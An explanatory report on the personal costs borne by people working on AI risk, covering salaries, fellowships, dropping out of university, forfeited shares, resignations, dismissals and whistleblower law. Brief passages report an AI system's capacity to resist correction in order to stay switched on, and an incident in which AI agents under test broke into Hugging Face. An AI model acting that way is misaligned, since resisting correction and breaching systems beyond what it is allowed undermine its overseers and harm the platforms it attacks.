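# The personal costs of working on AI risk: careers, relocation, family and wellbeing

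## The people who work on AI risk and what counts as a personal cost

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future. AI safety work, paid or unpaid, aims to reduce serious harm from advanced AI and includes technical research, policy, advocacy and support roles. Some people who do this work have given up salaries, degrees, home cities or relationships in the process. Public evidence about these losses is thin, consisting mostly of small surveys, records of where trainees went next, and personal accounts.

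### Why people enter the field

The case for worry starts from how companies build AI. Engineers train a modern system by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and nobody fully understands how the result works. Good behaviour in tests is therefore weak evidence of how the system will behave in situations the tests left out. People who fear a catastrophe add that once systems plan and act better than humans do, one with slightly wrong aims could resist correction, because staying switched on and gaining resources help with almost any aim. They think competition makes this worse, since a company or government that stops to check may lose its lead to one that does not. Many of them also worry about misuse, such as a small group using AI to seize power or build weapons.

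Many AI researchers reject parts of this argument or think the danger is too remote to plan a life around. The dispute matters less to an account of personal costs, because a student who left a degree unfinished has given it up whether or not the danger is real.

People rarely change careers out of worry alone. It also helps to believe that few people are working on the problem, so one more could make a difference. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, has long taught people to choose work this way, and many entered AI safety through it. The field also recruits deliberately. *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide by the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, cites a survey by Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, of several hundred people in the field. Over 60% named a specific recruiting or training project as one of the most important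 factors in how they chose their path.

AI timelines, or people's estimates of when AI will match or exceed humans at most tasks, add pressure. Someone who expects such systems within three years will see little point in a five-year doctorate. Kairos (2026), a non-profit that trains newcomers, reports that many more people are dropping out of university or leaving well-paid jobs in other industries, which it attributes to a stronger sense of urgency. SPAR, its research training programme, drew 6,000 applications in its latest round, up from 2,400 six months earlier. Many people told Kairos that recent events had triggered their interest, including the incident in which AI agents being tested at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models.

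Older entrants describe a slower decision. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to join the field. Besides fear of a catastrophe, they mentioned wanting to use their experience on something that mattered and feeling a responsibility heightened by parenthood or closeness to the technology. At least three had left stable, well-paid jobs while supporting families. Most came to the interviewers through an earlier article about hiring in AI safety, so the group probably overrepresents committed and frustrated people.

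Other people conclude that research will not be enough without political pressure. They lobby, protest or canvass for candidates who take the risk seriously, sometimes as a job and often in their spare time.

### Employers, grants and unpaid work

Safety teams inside AI companies pay best. They test models for dangerous abilities, study how training shapes a model's behaviour and design safeguards. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* (2026) advertised a San Francisco post at $350,000 to $500,000 a year. Even someone on that salary may have turned down more because, as 80,000 Hours points out, AI companies can pay millions of dollars to staff who speed up progress.

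Most former fellows who stay in the field work at non-profits, according to a rough count in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*. These organisations do research, policy analysis, training and grantmaking. Kairos offers generalists $105,000 to $145,000, or up to $200,000 in the San Francisco Bay Area, where its senior roles pay up to $270,000. Those are high salaries for a charity, and Kairos had just raised $50 million, so smaller groups may well pay less. Across the field, 80,000 Hours finds that the median technical role pays more than the median job in recruiting and training, and many organisations match private-sector pay for similar work.

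Governments also employ people to work on AI risk. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which works with AI companies and other governments, describes itself in *Research Engineer/Research Scientist* (2026) as the largest such body. An undated AISI advert, *Cyber Security researcher*, lists packages of £65,000 to £75,000 at one grade and £85,000 to £95,000 at the next, and asks for recruits who can stay at least 24 months. AISI's *Research Scientist* lists the same higher package, at least half of which is an allowance for technical skill on top of a base salary of £42,495. At $1.30 to the pound, that package is about a third of the bottom of Anthropic's range, although the two posts may differ in seniority.

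University researchers live on ordinary academic pay, which for a doctoral student means a stipend well below any of these salaries.

A fellowship is a fixed-term, usually funded training or research placement, often lasting two to six months. Pay varies a good deal:

- MATS (2026), one of the best-known programmes, gives fellows $5,000 a month for ten weeks, with housing, meals and travel on top.
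- Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, pays $8,400 a month on its Astra Fellowship.
- *Anthropic Fellows Program 2026*, an unofficial copy of that company's programme details, lists $3,850 a week for four months, or more than $16,000 a month.

The income stops when the placement ends, and many fellows then have to apply for something else. A second MATS announcement (2026) describes longer residencies of 6 to 24 months.

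Independent researchers have no employer. They ask a funder for enough money to cover some months of living and research, and ask again when it runs out. Advocacy groups pay some organisers, lobbyists and writers, and rely on volunteers for much of the rest. People also do a good deal of unpaid work to get hired. Most of the professionals in *New talent is coming to AI safety* reported spending hundreds of hours on applications, courses and conferences, and one had built AI evaluation tools at night and on weekends without pay. Advertised salaries don't show what doctoral students, grantees and campaigners live on, and these are the people most likely to be short of money.

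### How many people there are

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) gives the most detailed count of people working on AI safety, about 1,100 full-time equivalents, a unit in which two half-time workers count as one. Of these, 600 did technical work and 500 did policy, governance, advocacy and similar work. McAleese listed organisations known to work on AI safety, checked each one's team page, LinkedIn and published output, and then made what the post's comments describe as an intuitive guess at its staff numbers. 80,000 Hours estimates that the whole field was a few dozen people in 2017.

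The figure of 1,100 is probably too low. It leaves out company staff who work on safety only part of the time. One commenter noticed that McAleese's figures for past years rose with each revision, and suggested that the current count might be short by 50 to 100%; McAleese attributed the rise to a wider list of organisations and a simpler model. 80,000 Hours reports that nearly 1,000 former students of BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, now work full-time in safety roles. One course provider can hardly have taught nine-tenths of the field, so either the field is larger than McAleese found or the two sources define it differently. Kairos and Constellation (2026), in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers*, put the field at "a few thousand researchers" and a few hundred people in other roles, but don't explain how they arrived at those numbers.

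The companies' share is even harder to estimate. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (2026) wrote that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a short summary of the column, Olson counted about 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 at OpenAI and two or three at xAI. *Safety's rounding error* criticizes the count for not defining safety work, so it is unclear whether an engineer who stops a chatbot from giving bad medical advice belongs in it.

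Kairos and Constellation also project that research fellowships will train 2,000 to 2,500 people in 2026, and that programmes for journalists, policy staff, founders and organisers will train about 300 more. They extrapolated partly from data ending in late 2024. The research figure covers about twenty programmes, from intensive ones such as MATS to the part-time SPAR, which expects well over 500 participants in its current round.

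Adding the fellows to the staff to get a field of 3,500 would be misleading, because the two figures measure different things. McAleese's 1,100 is the amount of full-time work under way at one moment, while the fellowship figure is the number of places that people fill over twelve months. If every research place were full-time and lasted ten weeks, 2,000 to 2,500 of them would amount to only 380 to 480 person-years of work, and part-time places reduce that further. The same person may also hold two fellowships in one year and then take a staff job, and so be counted three times.

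Probably no more than a few thousand people work full-time on AI risk, with a similar number passing through temporary places each year. Neither figure includes volunteers, rejected applicants or people living on savings while they retrain, though these people can bear heavy personal costs without ever being hired.

### What counts as a personal cost

Working on AI risk has a personal cost when it leaves someone with less of something they value, such as income, free time, health or friendships, than they would probably have had otherwise. Each loss counts as a cost even if a gain elsewhere outweighs it. The net effect is the balance of losses and gains. Salary and friendship have no common unit, so the person usually has to judge that balance for themselves.

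This definition compares the work with what the person would probably have done otherwise. Opportunity cost instead uses the best alternative she gave up. Suppose a programmer could have joined a trading firm but would have taught mathematics. Her opportunity cost is measured against the trading salary, but her personal cost should be measured against the teaching salary. The comparison should also assume that her beliefs would have been the same. Someone convinced that AI may kill everyone would probably have been frightened as a teacher too, so only the fear that the work itself adds counts as a personal cost.

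A sacrifice is a cost that someone knowingly accepted. A researcher who moves abroad on a one-year grant, confident it will be renewed, and then loses the funding has borne a cost she never agreed to. Regret is a judgement people make afterwards, and it is a poor measure of cost. Some people lose a great deal and would do it again, while others lose little and still wish they had spent the years on something more useful. Harm by an employer, such as harassment or unpaid wages, is the employer's fault wherever it happens. Because it happens in every industry, it is a cost of AI safety work only if the person would probably have escaped it elsewhere.

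A hypothetical engineer leaves a $300,000 job at a software company for a $180,000 job at a safety non-profit, and likes the new work better. She still bears a cost of $120,000 a year, though she may well be better off overall. The lost pay and the enjoyment are worth recording separately because their effects on her can change independently. A new baby or a sick parent may make the missing money matter far more while the work stays just as enjoyable.

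A graduate who joins a company's safety team at $350,000 bears no financial cost if he would otherwise have earned $150,000 writing ordinary software. If he would otherwise have joined the same company's product team for $500,000, he is taking a pay cut. The financial cost therefore depends on what he would otherwise have earned as well as on his salary. He may also have abandoned a doctorate to take the job, which is a personal cost not reflected in his salary.

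The hardest case is a volunteer who keeps her old job and income, spends most evenings campaigning, and sees her relationship end after a year. The break-up counts as a cost if the relationship would probably have lasted without the campaign, which nobody can know for certain. Her account and her former partner's are both evidence, but they may disagree. He has lost something too, but the definition covers only the person doing the work.

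### What people gain

Many people find the work absorbing, at least to begin with. In an 80,000 Hours interview, the host Luisa Rodriguez described a high when she first became convinced that such risks were real. She felt she had learned something important and could act on it, and the ideas interested her in the way good science fiction does. Therapists with clients in the field told her this was common. Her guest Spencer Greenberg, who founded the self-improvement site ClearerThinking, mentioned meaning and connection to a community. He also thought people were partly attracted by the feeling of having special knowledge about the fate of the world, which draws people to many other ideas too. The high does not always last. In a small survey by Greenberg's team of people working on existential risk, animal welfare and similar causes, 45% had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

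Fellows quoted by Constellation praise the company of driven people who share their concern and the access to experienced researchers. The quotations come from a page advertising the fellowship, so they show what satisfied participants value but not how many were satisfied. According to 80,000 Hours, recruiters and organisers can advance quickly because their projects grow fast, and they often meet the people whose careers they changed.

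Working on AI risk can also ease the worry that led someone to it. Benjamin Todd, who co-founded 80,000 Hours, told Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we're updating our career advice*, that he feels "a bit less stressed" if he feels he is doing his part. If that is common, some people would be more anxious if they didn't do this work, and that relief should count as a benefit of it.

Benefits, like costs, should be compared with what the person's life would otherwise have been. Other jobs also offer good colleagues, interesting problems and a sense of meaning, so these count in favour of AI safety work only as far as it provides more of them than the alternative would have. The gain may be large for an engineer who was bored with selling advertising, while a doctor who left medicine may already have had most of these benefits.

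## Pay, shares, degrees and careers given up

Lost pay is the easiest personal cost to calculate. The opportunity cost of changing jobs can be worked out in a few lines of arithmetic, but the result depends heavily on how the person expects both the old career and the new one to go.

### A worked example

The engineer in this example is invented, but her stipend and non-profit salary match what employers advertised in 2026. She earns $200,000 a year at a software company and leaves for a ten-week MATS fellowship at $5,000 a month, which brings in about $11,500. She then looks for work for sixteen weeks without an income. Six months after quitting, she starts at a non-profit on $125,000 a year, the middle of the range Kairos offers generalists. These figures exclude tax, pay rises, shares, pension contributions and the free housing that comes with the fellowship.

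Five more years in the old job would pay her $1,000,000. The fellowship and four and a half years at the non-profit pay $574,000, so leaving costs her $426,000. She loses about a fifth of that in the first six months. Her old job was both her best alternative and what she would otherwise have done, so the $426,000 is her opportunity cost and her personal cost in money.

| What happens | Pay if she stays | Pay if she leaves | Cost of leaving |
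|---|---|---|---|
| Both jobs last five years | $1,000,000 | $574,000 | $426,000 |
| AI replaces her in either job after three years | $600,000 | $324,000 | $276,000 |
| AI replaces only the software job after three years | $600,000 | $574,000 | $26,000 |
| She returns to industry on her old salary after two years | $1,000,000 | $799,000 | $201,000 |
| She joins an AI company's safety team on $350,000 after two years | $1,000,000 | $1,249,000 | a gain of $249,000 |

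If she expects AI to replace her in either job after three years, the cost of leaving falls to $276,000, because she loses the salary difference for two fewer years. That doesn't make leaving safer, because she would have earned $324,000 instead of $600,000 by the time the work stopped, and she might have to live on her savings for a long time. If she is unsure, she can weight the two outcomes. At even odds between five years of work and three, the expected cost is $351,000.

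An engineer who joins the non-profit gives up very little pay if AI soon replaces programmers while the non-profit still needs people. An engineer who expects this thinks her salary would soon have ended anyway.

Returning to industry after two years roughly halves the loss, if she can still get her old salary. For every $10,000 a year less than that she earns, the loss grows by $30,000. The last row uses the bottom of the pay range that Anthropic advertised for an alignment researcher. At that salary the fellowship is a good investment, but many people apply for each such job, and she might have been able to get it without the fellowship.

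### Savings and pensions under short timelines

Short AI timelines can justify either spending or saving. Someone who expects a catastrophe within ten years has little use for a pension, but someone who expects automation to end paid work has a strong reason to save now, since this may be her last decade of earning a salary. Many people think both outcomes are possible.

In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a thread on the discussion site LessWrong, one commenter wrote that a choice about university should rest on the plausible futures in which it makes a difference. By the same reasoning, a researcher should save for the futures in which she grows old, because a pension is useless to her in the others. But saving may mean giving up a holiday or extra months of unpaid research now, and if the future is short, that is a real loss.

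Suppose she puts $10,000 into a pension at 30 and it earns 5% a year after inflation. At 65 she has about $55,000. If she thinks she has only an even chance of ever using it, the expected value is still $27,500. Spending the $10,000 today would be better only if that chance were below about 18%. This assumes a dollar at 65 is worth as much to her as a dollar at 30, which is doubtful if AI makes everything cheap or leaves her without wages.

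Cash is useful in more of these futures than a pension, which people usually can't draw on until late in life. Cash can pay for a job search, a gap between grants or unemployment caused by automation. At living costs of $4,000 a month, the engineer's sixteen weeks without income would use up nearly $15,000. A recent computer science graduate, commenting on *College life with short AGI timelines*, described living on savings while applying for fellowships and trying to split the time between AI safety and enjoying whatever years were left.

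### What mid-career entrants give up

A 45-year-old who moves into AI risk work usually loses more than the difference in pay. Someone who runs a department of sixty people and becomes a junior policy analyst gives up authority, and twenty years of knowledge about, say, payment systems may count for little in the new job. Her professional network also becomes much less useful, because the people who would recommend her, warn her off a bad employer or call her about an unadvertised post all work in the industry she left. She gradually loses touch with these contacts, so the longer she stays away, the less likely she is to return at her old level.

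Pensions can make it expensive to leave a job early. Some public employers base them on final salary and years of service. In a scheme that pays one-sixtieth of final salary for each year, a civil servant on £60,000 with 20 years' service has earned a pension of £20,000 a year. Five more years would raise it to £25,000. If she leaves now to live on research grants with no pension attached, she gives up that extra £5,000 a year in retirement, on top of any cut in pay.

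Loss of status is harder to quantify. A hospital consultant or law firm partner who moves into AI risk work gives up a title that strangers understand, and may go from hiring people to applying for jobs. Weak management puts off some experienced people who do get hired. Nobody seems to have measured how much income or seniority experienced entrants lose on average.

Older entrants also have advantages. Many have savings, some have a partner who earns a salary, and some hold a professional licence that lets them return to their old profession. A doctor who keeps up her registration can return to a hospital after two years more easily than a manager can get back a job that someone else has filled.

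### Students who left university

Students give up little current pay, but may lose a qualification that affects their earnings for decades. Alice Blair, who enrolled at MIT in 2023, told Forbes she was afraid she might not live to graduate because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. According to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, she had become a technical writer at the non-profit Center for AI Safety and did not plan to return to MIT. Blair was still posting the Center's newsletters in April 2026.

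Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) described two similar cases before hers. A student named Clymer saw no point in spending two more years on a diploma. He wanted to help prevent a catastrophe and to do the work while the job still existed. His officemate at the Center for AI Safety had left a computer science degree at Stanford because AI was developing so fast.

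A few named cases can make leaving university over AGI look more common than it is. *College life with short AGI timelines*, by a Harvard graduate, gives one of the few counts: about ten students in Boston dropped out or took leave because of AGI over three years. That is three or four a year, in a city where the graduate knew of more than 100 students considering AI safety work. The graduate expected many more to leave. Kairos has since reported a sharp rise in people leaving university, but gave no number. The known cases are also likely to be the successful ones, since a reporter can easily find a former student who now works at a non-profit but will seldom hear of one who left, found no work and moved back home.

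### Whether a degree is worth finishing

The argument for leaving university starts from a forecast that AI will soon do most jobs. Nikola Jurković, a Harvard graduate who had been active in its AI safety club, told Forbes in 2025 that AGI was perhaps four years away and full automation of the economy five or six. Gary Marcus, a researcher and critic of the industry, told the magazine that AGI within five years was extremely unlikely. AI has advanced a good deal since then, but forecasts can still be wrong by years in either direction. *College life with short AGI timelines* describes how its writer began university expecting AGI in 20 years, had shortened that to 3 by the final year, and later lengthened it to 5.

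If the forecast is right, university takes up a large share of a student's remaining working time. A student with two years left who expects automation in five would spend 40% of that time finishing her degree, compared with about 5% if she expected to work until about 62. Jurković likewise described each year in college as a year subtracted from a short career.

The argument also assumes that what she learns in those two years won't become useful soon enough. Over a 40-year career, a hard course in operating systems or statistical theory has decades to prove useful, and a student can't know in advance which courses she will need. Over five years, most of them probably won't help. The Harvard essayist stayed enrolled but acted on this reasoning by designing a special degree with few time-consuming requirements, which freed up hundreds of hours for AI safety. The essayist now regrets skipping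 some advanced statistics that turned out to matter at work.

A student thinking of dropping out also needs something better to do. When friends asked the essayist for advice, the reply was "Drop out to do what?" The essayist thought a full-time job in AI safety or a place on a programme such as MATS was a good reason to leave, but studying alone in the hope of getting a job was a poor one, since students can keep applying from university without leaving a gap in their CV.

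In *Arguments for and against me dropping out*, an undergraduate in Atlanta considered leaving university. The student had no settled plan beyond general work in AI safety, but wanted more time for it and was far from the field's centres in Berkeley and Washington. Against leaving, the student listed immaturity and the risk of rushing into short-term work without learning the fundamentals. But staying would mean putting perhaps 10% of the possible effort into classes. The fair comparison is therefore between leaving and a half-hearted degree, which is worth less than a full one but still ends in a diploma. One commenter suggested switching to an easier subject, and called a respectable degree "a pretty good insurance policy" in case AI took longer than expected.

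Finally, leaving has to be easy to reverse if the forecast turns out to be wrong. Many universities let students take a break and come back, so a student can often try a job without dropping out for good. The risk depends on the university's rules. MIT (2016) reported that about 150 students a year applied for readmission, that 65 to 75% succeeded at the first attempt, and that most of the rest got in later. The same report recommended replacing "withdrawal" and "readmission" with "leave" and "return". The readmission figures are ten years old, and they cover students who left for any reason, so someone who leaves in good standing for a job may well do better.

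International students run a larger risk. According to MIT's *Withdrawals or Leaves of Absence*, a student on leave may lose valid visa status and would then have to leave the United States. The Harvard essayist, an international student, would probably have dropped out by the third year but needed a bachelor's degree to stay in the country.

The argument also works better for some aims than for others. In *Should i drop uni, because of AI?*, a 19-year-old mathematics student was considering leaving to learn a trade or enjoy the next few years. Someone who had left a master's degree because of AI advised against it, since AI might arrive much later than predicted. The adviser did not regret leaving, but had left to help reduce the danger rather than to have a better life, and already held a bachelor's degree. A student with a job offer, a guaranteed right to return and no visa at stake gives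 up little by taking a year's leave, even if timelines are long. A first-year student who leaves to study alone could lose much more, and may not be able to do anything about AI risk that she couldn't have done while enrolled.

### Shares and promises of silence

Staff at AI companies often receive much of their pay in shares. The company grants a block of shares at the start, which the employee comes to own gradually (called vesting), commonly over four years. At many companies, no shares vest in the first year. Employees who leave early normally lose their unvested shares.

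Suppose a researcher joins a company with shares worth $400,000 that vest evenly over four years, and resigns after eighteen months. She keeps $150,000 worth and loses $250,000 worth. If the company's value has tripled in the meantime, the shares she loses are worth $750,000, so the faster a company grows, the more its staff lose by leaving.

Vested shares usually belong to the employee for good, but OpenAI's exit terms once put them at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in 2024, had nearly $2 million in vested shares. To be sure of keeping them, he had to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company. He refused, and OpenAI backed down after press coverage, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). In May 2024 the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested shares, whether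 or not they had signed. It also released them from these agreements, except where the company had promised not to criticise them in return.

Kokotajlo's refusal therefore no longer put his shares at risk, but when he made the decision he had expected that he might lose them. Under the old terms, resigning and keeping quiet would not have put them at risk. He told Fortune (2024) that his worries about OpenAI's culture began before November 2023, when the board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and soon reinstated him. Three board members focused on AGI safety lost their seats, which for Kokotajlo "sort of sealed the deal".

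### Two resignations from Anthropic

Mrinank Sharma resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026, warning that "the world is in peril". Jacob Coxon, who was 27, left Anthropic in September. He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from large amounts of data, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He had worked on building AI rather than making it safe, and said he was leaving the industry altogether. The Korea Times' *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported that he accused both companies of racing towards AI that improves itself. He considered Anthropic's efforts genuine, but did not believe any company could responsibly build AI that exceeds human ability without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

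People who resign in order to be heard can't know how large their audience will be. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Sharma's reached about 1 million in 48 hours. Lichtenberg attributed the difference mainly to timing, since public opposition to data centres had grown in the months between the two posts. The news reports give the pair's reasons for resigning but no figures for the pay or shares they lost.

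Some employees spoke out and stayed in their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, publicly backed Coxon's account of how staff see the danger, and put the risk of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. Two other Anthropic safety researchers publicly supported Coxon. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies had signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for slowing AI development. Signing probably carried little risk, since the signatories included Anthropic's co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist.

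Anthropic was preparing to list its shares on a stock market when Coxon resigned. Before a listing, employees may own valuable shares that they can't sell. Once the company is listed, they can sell the shares they own, usually after a waiting period of some months, which makes it easier for those with vested shares to leave. Someone who has sold a few million dollars' worth can take a non-profit salary, pay for her own research or fund other people's.

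A stock market listing can also make resigning harder for staff with several years of vesting ahead, because they can check every day how much money they would give up. Their wealth also depends more visibly on investors' opinion of the company, so an employee who publicly warned about its products could lower the value of their own shares. A fall in the share price would weaken both pressures.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

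People who don't want to leave their jobs can also risk losing them by speaking up. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press story *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (ABC News, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

OpenAI accused the three of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and gave no details of what the researchers had done. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company calling the investigation "thorough".

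The researchers disputed this in a public letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in separate posts. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, the independent non-profit that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and the letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. He believed that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term corporate interests.

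The two accounts may overlap. A researcher could break a rule about confidential information while doing safety work that he thought his job required. Without knowing what the three shared and what the policies allowed, outsiders can't tell whether the punishment was fair. The researchers also feared that how OpenAI talked about the dismissals had made their remaining colleagues less willing to disagree openly about safety.

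### Legal protection for people who speak out

Ordinary American whistleblower laws mainly protect people who report lawbreaking. They may not protect AI workers who warn about a dangerous system, because building one may be legal. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter in June 2024. They also objected to confidentiality agreements that stopped them from voicing their concerns.

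Protection can also depend on whom the worker tells. Politics and Rights Review's *Whistleblower Protection Should Follow the Warning* (2026) argues that American law punishes people who take a warning to the wrong audience, and that it should protect the warning itself. On its reading of current law, an engineer might be protected if she reported a danger to a regulator but not if she gave the same facts to a journalist.

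California has passed an AI safety law with protections for whistleblowers. Winshell (2025) writes in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed the group of workers who qualify and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026) describes a secure portal where the state's attorney general has invited AI workers to report such practices, anonymously if they choose. An employer can more easily guess who made an anonymous complaint when only a few people knew about the problem.

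There is also a proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act. The National Whistleblower Center, a US non-profit, was still campaigning for Congress to pass it in mid-October 2026.

Even under a good law, a worker has to prove why she lost her job. Sayidali and colleagues cite a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI alleged misconduct, which she denies, and said her objections played no part in the dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove retaliation in such a case. Korbak, Wang and Balesni could face the same difficulty, since OpenAI says it dismissed them for mishandling information. Korbak's case may be harder still if protection depends on whom a worker tells, because METR is a private evaluator, not a government agency.

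## Short contracts, repeated applications and gaps in work

Job insecurity means depending on short contracts, grants or repeated applications, whatever the level of pay. After the ten-week MATS fellowship, a researcher can receive a funded extension that pays $7,680 a month, a rate of about $92,000 a year, but may have no income after six months. A doctoral student lives on much less but usually has funding for several years. Someone on a six-month contract will struggle to get a mortgage and spends part of every contract looking for the next one.

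Jobs can be insecure even in a field with plenty of money. Donors may prefer to fund training places and short projects, and employers may have the budget for new staff but nobody to supervise them.

### From first course to permanent post

Newcomers typically begin with an introductory course, such as BlueDot's, which they can fit around a job or a degree. They then apply for paid fellowships. Those who are turned down often do a part-time research project, for example through SPAR, and cite that work when they apply again.

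The next steps can take more than a year. Applications for the autumn 2026 cohort closed on 7 June, and applicants heard back in late July or early August, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026*. The main programme runs from 28 September to 4 December, and extensions start about two weeks later. Extensions last six months by default, and fellows can then apply for six months more, according to MATS's *Summer 2022*, a page about an earlier cohort that also includes the current rules. A fellow accepted at each stage will have gone through three rounds of selection and lived on temporary funding, much as postdoctoral researchers do, for more than fourteen months.

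A fellow who still has no job when the extension ends can ask a funder for a grant, usually to continue the same research independently, and apply for jobs in the meantime. Some people skip most of these steps because an employer hires them straight from their first fellowship. Others get stuck early on. *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026* describes its writer's search for work with skills outside research and policy. After six months of treating paid work "like a side project" while looking for a way in, the writer had some promising leads but no contract.

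### A count of 647 fellows

Nobody knows exactly how often people go from one temporary place to another. Christopher Clay made the most useful count by going through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 current and former fellows by hand. They came from nine programmes that Clay thought could lead directly to a job. Of these people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship at some point, and 72 (11.1%) had done one afterwards. The six programmes with more than 50 profiles differed a good deal:

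| Programme | Profiles | Did another fellowship before | Did another fellowship afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 218 | 15.1% | 6.9% |
| GovAI | 118 | 12.7% | 10.2% |
| ERA | 84 | 9.5% | 20.2% |
| Pivotal | 67 | 11.9% | 14.9% |
| Talos Network | 62 | 17.7% | 19.4% |
| Apart Labs | 52 | 11.5% | 17.3% |

MATS tends to come late in the sequence and ERA early, so Clay described ERA as a feeder for other fellowships. These percentages represent small numbers of people, though (17 in the case of ERA's 20.2%).

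A fellow may take a second fellowship to move from technical work into policy, or because they have failed to find a job and need the stipend. One commenter on Clay's results compared repeat fellowships to the several internships that many undergraduates do, and another wondered how many people return mainly for the money. We can't tell from LinkedIn profiles, because people rarely list their reasons, their rejections or the months they spent without pay.

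The 11.1% probably understates how many people go on to further temporary work. Clay included people who were still on their fellowships or had only just finished, and counted further fellowships but not grants. Clay estimated that the profiles covered only a third to a half of all alumni. MATS alone had trained 446 fellows by early 2026, about twice as many as Clay found. People who have left the field have less reason to mention a fellowship on their profile, so the missing alumni may well have had a harder time. Their absence also weakens Clay's rough estimate that 80% of alumni still work in AI safety.

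### Getting into MATS

MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022. In summer 2025, according to its staff, it accepted 4.3%, or about 7% of those who completed every stage of the application.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* covers selection for summer 2026. Of 2,203 applicants, 1,991 passed a first screening by a language model. Language model scores then cut the number to 804. Mentors ranked 189 of these as people they might take, and 126 received offers, or 5.7% of applicants. Another 63 went on a waiting list. The 2026 figure may count applicants differently from the 2025 one, so it doesn't show that MATS has become easier to get into. Competition for places has grown. According to MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?*, completed applications rose from 878 to 2,210 in three cohorts.

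Fellows who get in have a much better chance at the next stage. About 75% continue into an extension, according to one MATS account, or more than 80%, according to a later announcement. Extensions make up roughly 60% of all fellows' time on the programme. The next big risk comes when the extension ends.

### After the extension

MATS followed up 36 fellows whose extensions ended in July 2024, and 18 replied about five months later. Three of the 18 had no paid position, six were doing independent research and four were doing doctorates. Most of the group had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned to do so and succeeded. It called the unemployment a partial failure of its own efforts to prepare fellows for life after the programme, and promised more career coaching and backup plans.

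Three people out of 18 is very weak evidence about fellows in general. Even if the 18 were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 41%. The sample wasn't random, because the other half of the group didn't reply. The rate for the whole group could be anywhere from 8%, if all the missing fellows had jobs, to 58%, if none did. The survey also covered only one cohort at one point in time, and the field has grown since.

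The number of unemployed respondents understates the insecurity. The unemployed and the six independent researchers together made up half of those who replied. In a separate survey of 16 fellows as the extension ended, between a third and a half raised worries about visas and the lack of jobs outside the Bay Area. A similar share mentioned unstable funding, and some felt they were taking large personal risks to get into the field.

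An earlier survey, from 2024, found that 29% of 72 alumni from MATS's first four programmes were doing independent research. One respondent had been applying for years to any AI safety job that fitted their constraints, and wrote that working on short-term grants was "too stressful for me now that I've tried it". The survey also found that 30% of respondents said they would have done MATS without a stipend. This enthusiasm makes unpaid or badly paid places easy to fill, at least with people who have savings.

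The newest alumni survey, which covered 123 former MATS fellows in the third quarter of 2025, doesn't update the 17% because the published analysis gives no unemployment rate. MATS also warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond. The analysis is inconsistent about the share working at AI safety organisations, which is between 83% and 100% for every cohort in the table but 50 to 80% or more in the text. The funding figures are more helpful. About 49 of the 106 people in the table had received funding since leaving MATS, and the share was highest among the early cohorts, who had had the most time to apply. Many alumni evidently keep raising money for their work after the fellowship ends.

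### What employers look for

At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. Technical organisations were short of senior researchers who could supervise others. Each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work suffers, so these organisations mostly hired people who needed very little supervision, even when they had money for more staff. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a review of about three years of writing on hiring, also found plenty of young researchers and too few people to mentor them.

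Junior candidates need supervised experience before anyone will hire them, but the organisations that could supervise them can't spare the time. Fellowships provide some of that experience, but several interviewees thought three months was too short to tell an independent researcher from someone who works well only under close guidance. Some suggested four-week work trials instead. These would let employers assess four or five times as many people, but would add another short placement for candidates to complete.

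The interviewees cared most about whether they, or a colleague they trusted, had worked with the candidate, and gave little weight to a glowing letter from an unknown professor. They also expected to need fewer junior technical staff within two to five years, because AI could do more of the work. Experienced engineers got better results from AI tools because they could spot and correct bad code.

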